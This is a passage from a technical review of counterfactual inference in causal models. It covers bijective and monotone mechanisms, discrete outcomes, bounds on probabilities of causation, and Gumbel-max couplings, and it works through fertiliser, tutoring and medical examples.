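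De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues then applied their flows to chest X-rays. A classifier's score for recognizing race changed by 0.05 percentage points on images with an altered race, compared with 8.6 points for an earlier model. Age estimates were less accurate than with the earlier model. These are tests of effectiveness, which a model with rotated noise could also pass.

### Allowing the direction to change

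In some physical systems, a fixed direction is clearly the wrong assumption. The same small disturbance may push an object left or right, depending on the angle at which a robot touches it. *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) therefore proposes a class of models whose mechanisms are bijective but can change direction depending on the causes.

Instead of a fixed direction, they require the conversion between a model's noise and that of any other model that fits the data to be the same for all values of the causes. They prove that, for bijective models with the same causal order and observations, this condition is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism, so the models agree on all counterfactual (level 3) answers.

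The proof is sound, but the condition assumes most of what the analyst needs to establish. Read literally, the condition excludes every model in which a continuous variable has a cause, because a rival model can always reverse the ranks for part of the cause's range. It even excludes the paper's main example, Y := sgn(X) × U, where sgn(X) is the sign of X. With normal noise, Y := U fits the same data, and the paper uses this pair to show that bijectivity is not enough.

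The idea is still useful to someone who knows where the direction changes. If an engineer knows that it reverses between x and x′, the formula for ranks becomes

y′ = F⁻¹(1 − F(y | x) | x′)

Tan and colleagues built a neural network that learns the directions as well as the mechanisms. On simulated data in which the direction flipped at a threshold, the network got the direction right 98% of the time and had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a monotone model. Observational data alone cannot determine the direction, so the network's accuracy must depend partly on restrictions built into it or on the design of the simulations.

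Tests in a physics simulator gave mixed results. One task asked whether a door would have opened if a robot had acted differently. Over three runs, the new network was right 96% of the time on average, compared with 71% and 55% for two strong competitors. One competitor predicted the door's angle more accurately but more often put it on the wrong side of the threshold for "open". In a pushing task, where the direction changed less often, a simple linear model was right 75% of the time and the new network only 56%.

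### What the theorems on hidden common causes require

In their basic form, all these repairs assume that the noise is independent of the causes. With a hidden common cause, a harvest's rank among fertilised fields no longer equals the rank of its noise, because fertilised fields may have unusually favourable noise. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues' theorems on instruments and recorded variables solve this problem, but only under demanding conditions.

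Suppose a lottery for fertiliser vouchers serves as the instrument, and let I show whether a farmer won a voucher. Measure the noise U as a rank from 0 to 1, and suppose that more noise always raises the harvest. For a given rank r, let y0 and y1 be the harvests that this noise produces without and with fertiliser. A field has U ≤ r exactly when it is unfertilised and yields at most y0, or is fertilised and yields at most y1. The lottery is unrelated to U, so for both values of I,

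P(X=0, Y ≤ y0 | I) + P(X=1, Y ≤ y1 | I) = r

This gives two equations for two unknowns. A cause with n values would have n unknown harvests for each rank, so the instrument must have at least n values.

The equations must also differ enough from each other. For each noise value u, the theorem requires the matrix of probabilities P(x | u, i) to have a determinant that stays away from zero. When the cause (fertiliser) and the instrument (the voucher) are both yes-or-no, the determinant is the difference the voucher makes to the chance of using fertiliser. The voucher must therefore influence the decision at every noise value. If farmers with the best fields ignore it, the condition fails for those fields. Every noise value must also have some chance of occurring with each value of the cause. Researchers cannot check these conditions directly because the noise is unobserved.

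The theorem for the backdoor criterion, where a recorded variable Z accounts for the confounding, also covers outcomes with several dimensions. It requires the noise distribution to shift with Z instead of requiring the mechanisms to be monotone. If the noise clusters in different places for different values of Z, a rotation that preserved the overall noise distribution would put those clusters in the wrong places, and the model would no longer fit the data.

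For an outcome with d dimensions, the theorem requires d + 1 suitable values of Z at each noise value. If the noise is two-dimensional and normal, with a round cloud whose centre moves with Z, the condition requires three values of Z whose centres form a triangle. If Z changes only the size of the cloud, a rotation remains undetectable.

In the ellipse task, this method had a 1% error when Z influenced both the angle and the ellipse. The 607% error came from a version in which the researchers shuffled the angles, which removed the confounding, and trained the network without Z. The version with confounding was easier because Z carried information about the noise. The theorem doesn't require Z to influence the cause, so recording such a variable could also help in a randomized trial.

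Two restrictions limit its use. For a given noise value, the effect of the cause must not depend on Z, so soil quality would not qualify as Z if fertiliser worked better on good soil. The cause must also be continuous, because the proof uses small changes in it. The theorem therefore does not cover the method's video-streaming test, in which the player chose from a fixed list of bitrates, but the method still removed most of the error there.

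De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues extend the result for instruments to outcomes with several dimensions, again by assuming the cheapest map.

### How a user can notice the problem

A model can fit the data well even when its counterfactuals are arbitrary, so Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman suggest training a second model that fits equally well but whose counterfactuals differ as much as possible from the first model's. The size of the difference shows how wrong the first model could be. The NCM algorithm uses a similar search.

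They tested this on simulated handwritten digits, where stroke thickness affects brightness through a monotone mechanism. The fit worsened as soon as the models disagreed, as the theorem on ranks predicts. With a two-dimensional outcome generated by a random network, the fit stayed good until the squared disagreement was about as large as the squared change the intervention typically made, and a user could hardly rely on counterfactuals with errors that large.

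Training several copies from different random starting points is a check that takes less computation. If copies that fit equally well give clearly different counterfactuals, the data do not determine the answer. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they do, because the copies share the same restrictions. Ten monotone models trained on data from the flip rule would all wrongly predict 1.5 for the untreated case with Y=1.5. The deliberate search has the same limitation. In the digit test, both models had the form of the true mechanism built in, so the search could not have found an alternative of a different form.

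Some of the uncertainty can appear in the output. CAFE, the pretrained system of Han and colleagues, returns a distribution over counterfactual outcomes. CAFE assumes additive noise, so a fully observed case has only one possible counterfactual outcome once the graph and the effects of the causes are known, and the distribution should shrink to a point. It should stay spread out if several graphs remain plausible.

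In the fertiliser data without soil records, for example, if fertiliser affects the harvest and there is no hidden common cause, the field with X=1 and Y=6 would have yielded 2.5 without the extra unit. If the harvest affects fertiliser instead, the field would still have yielded 6. Both models are linear with normal noise and fit equally well, so a predictor that assigns them equal prior probability should give each answer a probability of one half, however many fields the data include.

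A narrow distribution is only as reliable as the assumption of additive noise. The plain rule is additive and fits data from the flip rule perfectly, so a predictor limited to additive models could give a narrow distribution around the wrong answer. Comparing models that make different assumptions is more informative. For example, the models could reverse the order of an outcome's parts, rescale the noise or let the direction change between treated and untreated cases.

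## Why models with discrete variables are often limited to the first two levels

With continuous variables, abduction gives a single noise value, and the difficulty is knowing whether it is right. With a discrete outcome, such as a grade or a yes-or-no answer, abduction usually gives a range of noise values. Sick and Dürr use the example of school grades for running 100 metres. All students whose times fall within a certain range get the same grade, so the grade doesn't show whether a student only just earned it or almost earned a better one. On a wet track, a student who only just earned the grade might have dropped to a lower one, while a faster student with the same grade kept theirs.

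### From a range of noise to several outcomes

In the TRAM-DAG for harvests graded poor, fair or good, the cut-points are −1 and 1 and the noise U is logistic. If a particular field was graded "fair", abduction shows only that its U lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose sowing a month later would have raised both cut-points by 0.5, to −0.5 and 1.5. One of the new cut-points falls inside the field's interval and splits it in two.

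| Noise | Actual grade | Grade if sown late |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and −0.5 | Fair | Poor |
| Between −0.5 and 1 | Fair | Fair |

The chance of each grade is the probability of its part divided by the probability of the whole interval. The chance that this field would have been poor is therefore

(F_U(−0.5) − F_U(−1)) / (F_U(1) − F_U(−1)) = 0.1086 / 0.4621 = 0.235

If a field that is actually fair had been sown late, the chance that it would still have been fair is 0.765. It could not have been good, because that would require U to be above 1.5. The actual grade is informative, since 38% of all fields would be poor if sown late, compared with 23.5% of those that are actually fair.

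Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, give a general formula for normal noise, and it has the same form for any continuous noise. Suppose the actual outcome places U between a and b, and with the imagined causes, outcome k would require U to lie between c and d. The probability of outcome k is then

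(F_U(min(b, d)) − F_U(max(a, c))) / (F_U(b) − F_U(a))

or 0 if the two intervals do not overlap.

The formula gives a definite answer for a field that was actually poor. Its U is below −1, which is also below the new cut-point of −0.5, so it would have been poor if sown late. But a good field would have stayed good with probability 0.68 and dropped to fair with probability 0.32. With a hundred narrow grades instead of three, the possible answers would usually be a few neighbouring grades, and treating the variable as continuous would do little harm.

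### Why bijective mechanisms rarely fit discrete data

A discrete noise term with exactly one value for each outcome would avoid these ranges. The mechanism would then be bijective, and abduction would recover the noise exactly. But hardly any discrete data fit such a mechanism.

To see why, suppose that Y has the same K possible values for every value of its causes X, that its mechanism f is bijective, and that U is independent of X.

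1. Each outcome comes from one noise value, so U has K possible values, u_1 to u_K. Call their probabilities r_1 to r_K.
2. U is independent of X, so these probabilities are the same for every value x of the causes.
3. Among cases with X=x, the outcome f(x, u_k) occurs exactly when U = u_k, so its probability is r_k.

The outcome probabilities are therefore the same K numbers for every x, and the causes can only change their order. If Y is a yes-or-no variable and P(Y=1) is 0.2 for one value of X, it must be 0.2 or 0.8 for every other value, so a bijective mechanism cannot represent a treatment that raises the recovery rate from 20% to 50%.

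Hidden common causes make step 2 fail for observational data, but the same reasoning applies to a trial because an intervention doesn't change the distribution of U. In the drug example, 25% of the population would survive if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did. No bijective mechanism with a two-valued noise term could produce both figures.

*Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) makes the same point about flows that act directly on discrete values. These flows can reassign the noise's probabilities to different values but cannot change the probabilities themselves, so uniform noise always produces uniform outcomes. In an example from *Latent Normalizing Flows for Discrete Sequences* (2019), the task is to learn how often each word comes first in a set of documents. Counting the first words would work well, but a flow with uniform noise could not learn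 their frequencies.

Transforming several variables together does not remove the problem. Suppose the four combinations of two yes-or-no variables have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If a bijection produced them from two independent yes-or-no noise terms, the four numbers would split into two pairs with equal products. The closest split gives 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so no such bijection exists. A single noise term with four values could produce both variables instead. That is harmless in a model that only describes data, but in a causal model, noise that two variables share is a hidden common cause.

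### The exceptions

Some discrete mechanisms are bijective. Suppose a noisy line sends a 0 or a 1 and flips it 10% of the time, so that Y := X xor U, where U is 1 with probability 0.1. The chance of receiving a 1 is 0.1 if the sender sends 0 and 0.9 if the sender sends 1, so changing the input swaps the two outcome probabilities.

*Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (2009) extends this to variables with more values through clock arithmetic, in which counting starts again from 0 after the last value. *Identifiability of an Integer Modular Acyclic Additive Noise Model* (2014) points out that with two values this arithmetic is xor. Clock arithmetic suits variables that are naturally cyclic, such as angles.

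The mechanism may not be bijective even when the probabilities fit a bijective model. Suppose the sender transmitted a 0 and a 1 arrived. In the xor model, U must have been 1, so a transmitted 1 would have arrived as a 0. But a threshold model fits the probabilities equally well. In that model, U is uniform between 0 and 1, and a 1 arrives if U is below 0.1 when the sender transmits 0, or below 0.9 when the sender transmits 1. U must then have been below 0.1, so a transmitted 1 would have arrived as a 1.

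The two models agree on every observation and experiment but give opposite answers to counterfactual questions. An engineer who knows that interference flips whatever is on the line has good reason to choose the xor model, but the data alone give no reason to prefer it.

Sick and Dürr write that bijective models are restricted to continuous variables, whereas Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues state that their theorem on ranks also covers discrete ones. It does, but it is seldom useful there because its mechanisms must be monotone in a fixed direction. There is only one way to match K noise values to K outcomes in increasing order, so the mechanism would have to be the same for every value x of the causes, and the causes would have no effect.

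The theorem is more useful when the causes change which outcomes are possible. Suppose a shop has U boxes in stock and receives X more, so it now has Y := X + U. If we know that 10 boxes arrived and the shop now has 25, we can infer that it had 15 before and would now have 19 if 4 had arrived instead.

### Adding noise to make a variable continuous

Dequantization adds random noise to a discrete variable so that a normalizing flow can handle it. Javaloy and colleagues use this technique, as does the method in *Deep Learning With DAGs* (2024), which adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1/6 and recovers the original value by rounding. The mechanism for the noisy variable can then be bijective, and the flow gives a single counterfactual for each case.

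The apparent precision comes from the random number. Code the grades poor, fair and good as 0, 1 and 2, and suppose that the program adds e, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to the fair field's grade. If a monotone flow fits the altered data exactly, the field's rank among fields sown at the usual time is

0.269 + 0.462 × e

because 26.9% of fields are poor and 46.2% are fair. The field keeps this rank in the imagined world, where the lowest 37.8% of fields are poor. The flow therefore answers "poor" if e is below 0.235 and "fair" otherwise.

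A user who adds the noise once gets a definite grade, but repeating the procedure with new random numbers would give "poor" 23.5% of the time, matching the distribution from the cut-points. Javaloy and colleagues acknowledge that any continuous distribution behind the discrete values is unknown and cannot be recovered. Their theory can guarantee a unique counterfactual for the altered variable, but that variable includes noise that the user made up.

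### In what sense counterfactuals are "not possible"

Sick and Dürr write that counterfactual queries are "not possible" for discrete or mixed TRAM-DAGs, which they see as a fundamental limitation of models that obtain an ordinal variable by dividing up a continuous hidden one. Their argument supports a narrower claim, which they also make, that there is generally no unambiguous counterfactual value. A mixed TRAM-DAG can represent an answer to a counterfactual query, but that answer is usually a distribution instead of one value, and the data do not determine the distribution without further assumptions.

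*Computing Counterfactuals*, a guide to the causal inference library DoWhy, says that the library simulates interventions for any type of data but supports counterfactuals only for continuous data. The guide adds that mechanisms without an inverse would generally give a distribution of counterfactuals. The restriction therefore reflects what the developers have implemented, not a mathematical impossibility.

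The probability of 0.235 for the fair field depends on an assumption about the hidden noise, but not on its logistic shape. With normal noise, the cut-points that give the same grade frequencies are about −0.62 and 0.62 at the usual sowing time, and −0.31 and 0.91 for late sowing. The probability that the fair field would have been poor is still 0.235, as it is in every TRAM-DAG that fits these frequencies.

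The counterfactual answer depends on the assumption that a single noise term puts the fields in the same order whether the farmer sows early or late. Suppose late sowing reverses the order, perhaps because the fields that suffer most from an early frost do best when sown after it. We could model this by applying the late-sowing cut-points to −U instead of U. Logistic noise is symmetric, so each grade would be as common as before, both in the records and in every trial. But in the original model, a field that was actually poor would certainly have been poor if sown late. In the new model, that field has −U above 1, so it would have been good with probability 0.68 and fair with probability 0.32.

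An analyst who wants a level 3 answer therefore has to justify an assumption about the noise or accept a range of possible probabilities.

The stroke study by Herzog and colleagues stays at level 2, although it calls its main quantity an "individualized treatment effect". Two patients with the same age, stroke severity and earlier disability have the same effect, even if one recovered and the other died. Whether the patient who died would have lived with the other treatment is a level 3 query.

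If someone used the same TRAM-DAG for that query, its single linear shift for the treatment would imply that thrombectomy never leaves anyone more disabled. This follows from the model's form and is not a finding about patients.

### Judging a mixed model one query at a time

The restriction to the first two levels applies to particular queries in a mixed TRAM-DAG, so Sick and Dürr's conclusion that it applies to the whole model is too broad. In their mixed example, X1 and X2 are continuous, X3 has four ordered categories, X1 affects X2, and both affect X3. What X3 would have been if X2 had been different is generally uncertain. But X3 does not affect X2, so it does not prevent the model from answering what X2 would have been if X1 had been different.

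The following steps show whether the counterfactual for a continuous target variable is exact, assuming that the causal graph is correct, there are no hidden common causes, the records of the case are complete, and the model has learned the observed distribution.

1. Find the variables downstream of the one that the intervention sets. All others keep their recorded values.
2. Of these, keep the target and any variables through which the intervention could affect it.
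3. If all the remaining variables are continuous and their mechanisms are monotone in a fixed direction, the answer is exact. If one of them is discrete, the answer is generally a distribution that rests on assumptions about that variable's noise.

Discrete variables elsewhere in the graph, including the one that the intervention sets, do no harm.

The fertiliser example can illustrate this with two more variables. Let H be 1 if the farmer hires help for the harvest and 0 otherwise, and let P be the profit. The mechanisms are

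Y := 2X + 3Z + U_Y

H := 1 if U_H > 5 − Y, and 0 otherwise

P := 3Y − 4H + U_P

where U_H is logistic and all the noise terms are independent. Suppose that a field had soil quality Z=1, fertiliser X=1 and harvest Y=6, and that the farmer hired help and made a profit of 15. Abduction gives U_Y = 1 and U_P = 15 − 18 + 4 = 1, but for the hiring decision it gives only U_H > −1.

If the farmer had spread no extra fertiliser (X=0), the harvest would have been 4, and the farmer would have hired help only if U_H was above 1. Given that U_H was above −1, the probability that it was also above 1 is 0.269/0.731, or about 37%.

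| Query about this field, with X=0 | Discrete variable that matters | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would the harvest have been? | None | 4 |
| Would the farmer have hired help? | The hiring decision | Yes (37%) or no (63%) |
| What would the profit have been? | The hiring decision | 9 (37%) or 13 (63%) |
| What would the profit have been if the farmer had been made to hire help? | None, because the intervention sets it | 9 |

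The same model answers the first query exactly but gives only probabilities for the second. The third query shows that a continuous target is not enough for an exact answer, because fertiliser affects profit partly through the decision to hire help. The model still narrows the profit to two values, and only their probabilities depend on assumptions about U_H. The two values differ by the cost of the help, so if help cost almost nothing, the uncertainty about hiring would hardly matter for the profit.

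If a discrete variable lies on the causal path, a mistake about its noise can lead to errors in the variables after it. Sinnott and colleagues tested this on simulated data, using Gaussian processes (a statistical method for learning flexible curves) instead of neural networks. In their simulation, a continuous variable affected an ordinal one with three categories, and both affected a third variable with three unordered categories. They intervened on the continuous variable and compared the predicted counterfactual distributions with the true ones. They measured error as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.

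Sinnott and colleagues modelled the ordinal variable in two ways. The correct model used a single noise term with cut-points, while the other treated the categories as unordered and gave each its own noise term.

| Model of the ordinal variable | Error in its fitted probabilities | Error in its counterfactuals | Error in the third variable's counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered categories | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
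| Unordered categories | 0.037 | 0.274 | 0.091 |

Both rows used the same model for the third variable, and its mechanism had the correct form. The third variable's counterfactual error still doubled when the ordinal variable before it had the wrong kind of noise.

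## Getting counterfactual answers for discrete outcomes from bounds or added assumptions

An analyst who needs a level 3 answer about a discrete outcome can report the whole range that the data allow, or add an assumption that narrows it. To compare the options, suppose a school holds a lottery for tutors. X is 1 for students who get a tutor, and Y is 1 for students who pass the exam. Because of the lottery, X and Y have no hidden common cause. The pass rates are

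P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.3

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.6

### Bounds from the lottery alone

Students fall into four types, depending on how they would do with and without a tutor. The last two columns show two ways of dividing the students among the types.

| Type | Without a tutor | With a tutor | Fewest helped | Most helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | Pass | Pass | 0.3 | 0 |
| Helped | Fail | Pass | 0.3 | 0.6 |
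| Harmed | Pass | Fail | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fails either way | Fail | Fail | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The students who would pass with a tutor are those who pass either way and those who are helped, so these two shares add up to 0.6. The students who would pass without one are those who pass either way and those who are harmed, which gives 0.3. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives

share helped = 0.3 + share harmed

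At least 0.3 of the students are therefore helped. The share can't exceed 0.6, because everyone who is helped passes with a tutor. Both extremes in the table reproduce the pass rates exactly, so the data can't narrow the range further.

The share of students the tutor helps is the probability that the tutor is necessary and sufficient for a pass. It excludes students the tutor harms. The share whose result depends on the tutor includes both groups and could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

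Of the students without a tutor, 70% failed. Each of them is either the helped type or the type that fails either way, so the chance that such a student would have passed with a tutor is the share helped divided by 0.7, which is between 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. For a student who had a tutor and passed, the chance that they would have failed without one is the share helped divided by 0.6, which is between 0.5 and 1.

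Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, give the general formula. If p0 and p1 are the probabilities of Y=1 under do(X=0) and do(X=1), then

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

Courts have often required that an exposure more than double the risk of a disease before holding someone responsible for it. If there is no confounding, a doubled risk implies that at least half of the exposed patients with the disease would have avoided it without the exposure. But a smaller increase does not imply that fewer than half would have. If the risk rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the probability that an exposed patient with the disease would have avoided it without the exposure could still be anything from 0.4 to 1.

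The formula for the share helped holds even if there are hidden common causes, as long as p0 and p1 come from a trial. Tian and Pearl also give bounds that combine a trial with ordinary records, and these can be narrower. In the earlier drug example, 25% of the population would survive if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did, so from the trial alone, the drug could save anywhere from 0 to 25% of people. In the records of ordinary practice, 44% survive, which is 4 points more than if nobody took the drug, so the drug must save at least 4%. Similar counting lowers the upper limit to 15%, and the true figure is 7.5%.

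Recording more about each case can also narrow the bounds. Suppose the pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 among the half of the students with good earlier marks, and from 0.1 to 0.3 among the rest. The overall rates are still 0.3 and 0.6. The share helped is between 0.4 and 0.5 in the first group and between 0.2 and 0.3 in the second, so over all students it is between 0.3 and 0.4, compared with between 0.3 and 0.6 when earlier marks are not used.

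For larger problems, a computer can find the bounds by linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a sum under linear constraints. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) adds constraints from whatever part of the causal graph the analyst knows. Xia and colleagues developed a search with two neural models that has the same aim.

Bounds are the safest choice because they add no assumption about the mechanism, and they are enough if every answer in the range leads to the same decision. They work less well for continuous outcomes. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, proved that if the mechanism can be any smooth function of several noise terms, the bounds on the expected counterfactual outcome generally cover the whole range of possible outcomes.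 The paper narrows the bounds by limiting how sharply the mechanism can curve, but the analyst has to choose the limit.

### Assuming that nobody is harmed

For a yes-or-no outcome, monotonicity means that the cause never changes the outcome in the unwanted direction. In the example, this means no student would pass without a tutor but fail with one. The share harmed is then 0, so the share helped is exactly 0.3, and the probability that a student who failed without a tutor would have passed with one is 0.43.

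The interval calculation used earlier for the graded harvests also gives (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.43, because its single noise term ranks the students in the same order with and without a tutor.

The assumption is easy to defend for some causes. If X were a second attempt at the exam, with only the better mark counting, it could not make anyone fail. A tutor could make a student fail, for instance by taking up time the student would have used better alone. Some harm is even more plausible for most medical treatments.

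Data can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it. Suppose a tutor raised the pass rate from 0.1 to 0.8 for half the students and lowered it from 0.5 to 0.4 for the other half. The overall rates would again be 0.3 and 0.6, but the tutor would harm at least a tenth of the second group.

Combining a trial with ordinary records gives another test. If the drug in the earlier example never killed anyone, survival would be at least as high with everyone taking it as under ordinary practice. If it never saved anyone, survival would be at least as high with nobody taking it. Survival is 44% under ordinary practice, higher than under either alternative (25% and 40%), so the drug must save some people and kill others.

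### Assuming that the outcome is partly chance

In an SCM, the noise terms determine every outcome, so a student would get the same result if the day could be repeated. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study models in which some chance remains after all the causes are fixed. If the exam result were pure chance apart from the tutor, a student's failure without a tutor would carry no information about what would have happened with one. That student would have passed with a tutor with probability 0.6, and the share of students helped would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

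This requires that the model leave out no cause of the result, which is hard to believe for students, who differ in ability and preparation. Watson and Beckers also consider models with both unrecorded differences and real randomness. Applied here, one of their conditions is that every student's chance of passing is between 10% and 90%, with or without a tutor. The share helped is then between 0.36 and 0.52.

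| Assumption | Share helped | Chance that a student who failed without a tutor would have passed with one |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the lottery | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.86 |
| A tutor never harms anyone | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Each student's chance of passing is between 10% and 90% | 0.36 to 0.52 | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| The result is pure chance apart from the tutor | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The second and third assumptions contradict each other. If every result involves real chance, some students will be lucky without a tutor and unlucky with one.

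### Ordered classes

With more than two classes, monotonicity is generally not enough to determine the joint distribution of the outcomes with and without treatment. For three classes, this distribution has eight free parameters. The separate distributions of the two outcomes fix four and monotonicity fixes three more, which leaves one undetermined.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* with data on a job training programme. They sorted incomes into zero, low (below $2,650) and high, and asked what participants with a high income would have earned without the training.

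| Assumption | Would have earned less | Would have had a low income | Would have had no income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about the mechanism | 17% to 88% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 68% |
| Training never lowers income | 17% | 0 to 17% | 0 to 17% |
| Training never lowers income and raises it by at most one class | 17% | 17% | 0% |

Monotonicity determines how many people would have earned less, but not how much less. The last assumption determines both, and data can sometimes refute it. It is plausible when the classes are broad compared with the treatment's effect.

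A more common approach is to choose a coupling, a joint distribution for the actual and counterfactual outcomes that matches each outcome's own distribution. The comonotone coupling uses one shared noise value for both outcomes, so every case keeps its rank. Models with cut-points, such as the TRAM-DAG for graded harvests, use this coupling. For the training data, it gives the same answers as the last row of the table. It is justified if the unrecorded influences on a case amount to a single advantage or disadvantage that has the same direction with and without the treatment.

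### Unordered classes

A shared noise value also requires the classes to have an order. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows the consequences for four unordered classes, here called A to D.

| Class | Probability in the actual situation | Probability in the imagined situation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
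| C | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A model can draw noise uniformly between 0 and 1 and give each class an interval as long as its probability. If the intervals are in the order A, B, C, D, a case in class B has noise between 0.25 and 0.5. In the counterfactual situation, the class probabilities change and that range belongs to C. If the order is A, B, D, C, it belongs to D instead. Each order therefore gives a certain but different answer for the same case, and no data can show which order is right.

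The first answer is also strange, because C became less likely while B's probability stayed the same. Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition called counterfactual stability to rule out such answers. Under this condition, a case can move from its actual class to another only if the other class's probability was multiplied by a larger factor. The factors are 1 for B, 0.83 for C and 2.5 for D, so a case in class B can stay there or move to D. With only two classes, the condition implies monotonicity.

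They also gave a mechanism that satisfies the condition. The Gumbel-max mechanism gives each class k its own noise term and picks the class with the highest total:

Y := the class k with the largest log p_k + G_k

Here p_k is the probability of class k given the causes, and the G_k are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution. A program can generate each one as −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. With this noise, class k is chosen with probability exactly p_k.

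For abduction, a program draws noise values that are consistent with the observed class. It first draws that class's total, then draws noise for the other classes so that their totals are lower. The table shows one possible draw for a case in class B.

| Class | Noise | Total in the actual situation | Total in the imagined situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.89 | Impossible |
| B | 2.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
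| C | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.39 |
| D | 2.00 | 0.39 | 1.31 |

With this draw, the case would have been in class D. Over many draws, it stays in B 77% of the time and moves to D 23%. It never moves to C, because C's total falls while B's stays the same.

The mechanism works with any model that outputs class probabilities, so it is easy to add to a neural causal model. Pawlowski and colleagues suggested using it for discrete variables in their deep SCM.

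### Objections to the Gumbel-max mechanism

Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, show that counterfactual stability can allow answers that it seems designed to exclude. Suppose that patients have bad, better and best outcomes with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Suppose also that a doctor knows the treatment never makes anyone worse. If a patient's outcome was "better" without treatment, counterfactual stability still allows a bad outcome with it, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" but not that of "bad".

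We can calculate how much this matters using a formula for the chance that a case has the same class in both situations, from *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021).

| Outcome with treatment for this patient | One shared noise value | Gumbel-max | All counterfactually stable mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0% | 6% | 0 to 33% |
| Better | 67% | 67% | 67% |
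| Best | 33% | 27% | 0 to 33% |

A second problem, shown in the last column, is that many mechanisms satisfy counterfactual stability, so the condition is not a reason to prefer the answer Gumbel-max gives. Haugh and Singal therefore recommend calculating bounds over all the mechanisms that satisfy whatever conditions the analyst can defend. They developed their method for cases such as one where a court wants to know the chance that scans would have saved a patient who died of breast cancer after her insurer refused to pay for them. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) instead narrows the set of mechanisms with a stronger condition, counterfactual ordering, which implies stability.

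Gumbel-max also changes more outcomes than necessary. In the example with three outcomes, 88% of patients have the same outcome in both situations under Gumbel-max, compared with 90% under the shared noise value, which is the highest share possible. Lorberbom and colleagues proved that no single mechanism can reach this maximum for every pair of distributions over three classes. They instead train a mechanism to do well on a chosen measure, such as giving less variable estimates of a treatment's effect. This can make estimating level 2 quantities more efficient, but it gives no evidence about what would have happened to a particular patient.

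Gumbel-max is easiest to justify when the real process works by adding noise to scores. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) considers Thurstone's model of choice, in which a decision-maker adds independent noise to each option's score and picks the option with the highest total. If the probabilities also have the softmax form, in which each is proportional to the exponential of its score, Gumbel-max is the only mechanism that fits. This model might describe a shopper choosing between brands, but it's much harder to defend for a patient's blood group or diagnosis.

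An uncertain mechanism can still help find cases to examine. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and trained a program to choose treatments from their records. Standard evaluation methods wrongly predicted that the program would do better than the simulated doctors. The Gumbel-max counterfactuals overestimated the program's performance just as much, but they identified patients who had died and whom the program would supposedly have saved. In one of these cases, the program would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The model hadn't included blood sugar, which explained the overestimate.

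### Adding noise to class numbers

Dequantization, which adds random noise to a discrete variable, implicitly chooses a coupling. Javaloy and colleagues assume that the discrete value is the whole-number part of a continuous variable with a monotone mechanism. This assumption treats the classes as ordered by their numbers and gives the comonotone coupling.

For a student who failed without a tutor, the answer would be a pass for 43% of the random numbers the program might add, which matches the probability under monotonicity.

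For ordered classes, dequantization is therefore justified when the comonotone coupling is. For unordered classes, the answer depends on an arbitrary numbering. With the classes A to D, swapping the numbers of C and D would change the counterfactual for a case in class B from C to D. A flexible enough flow would fit the data equally well with either numbering.

### What the wrong coupling costs

Sinnott and colleagues measured how much the choice of coupling matters. They built four artificial causal models, including the three-variable chain described earlier, and generated 500 cases from each. They then compared the fitted models with the true ones for eight combinations of an actual case and an intervention, and ran the experiment ten times with new data. The unordered method used Gumbel-max noise, and the ordered one used cut-points.

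The table shows the average error in the fitted probabilities ("fit") and in the counterfactual distributions ("counterfactual"). The last two rows come from the chain, where the ordered variable affects the unordered one.

| Variable | Unordered method: fit | Unordered method: counterfactual | Ordered method: fit | Ordered method: counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
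| Three unordered classes | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.184 | 0.173 |
| Three ordered classes, two interacting causes | 0.078 | 0.231 | 0.045 | 0.068 |
| Three ordered classes, in the chain | 0.037 | 0.274 | 0.027 | 0.045 |
| Three unordered classes, at the end of the chain | 0.070 | 0.044 | 0.223 | 0.213 |

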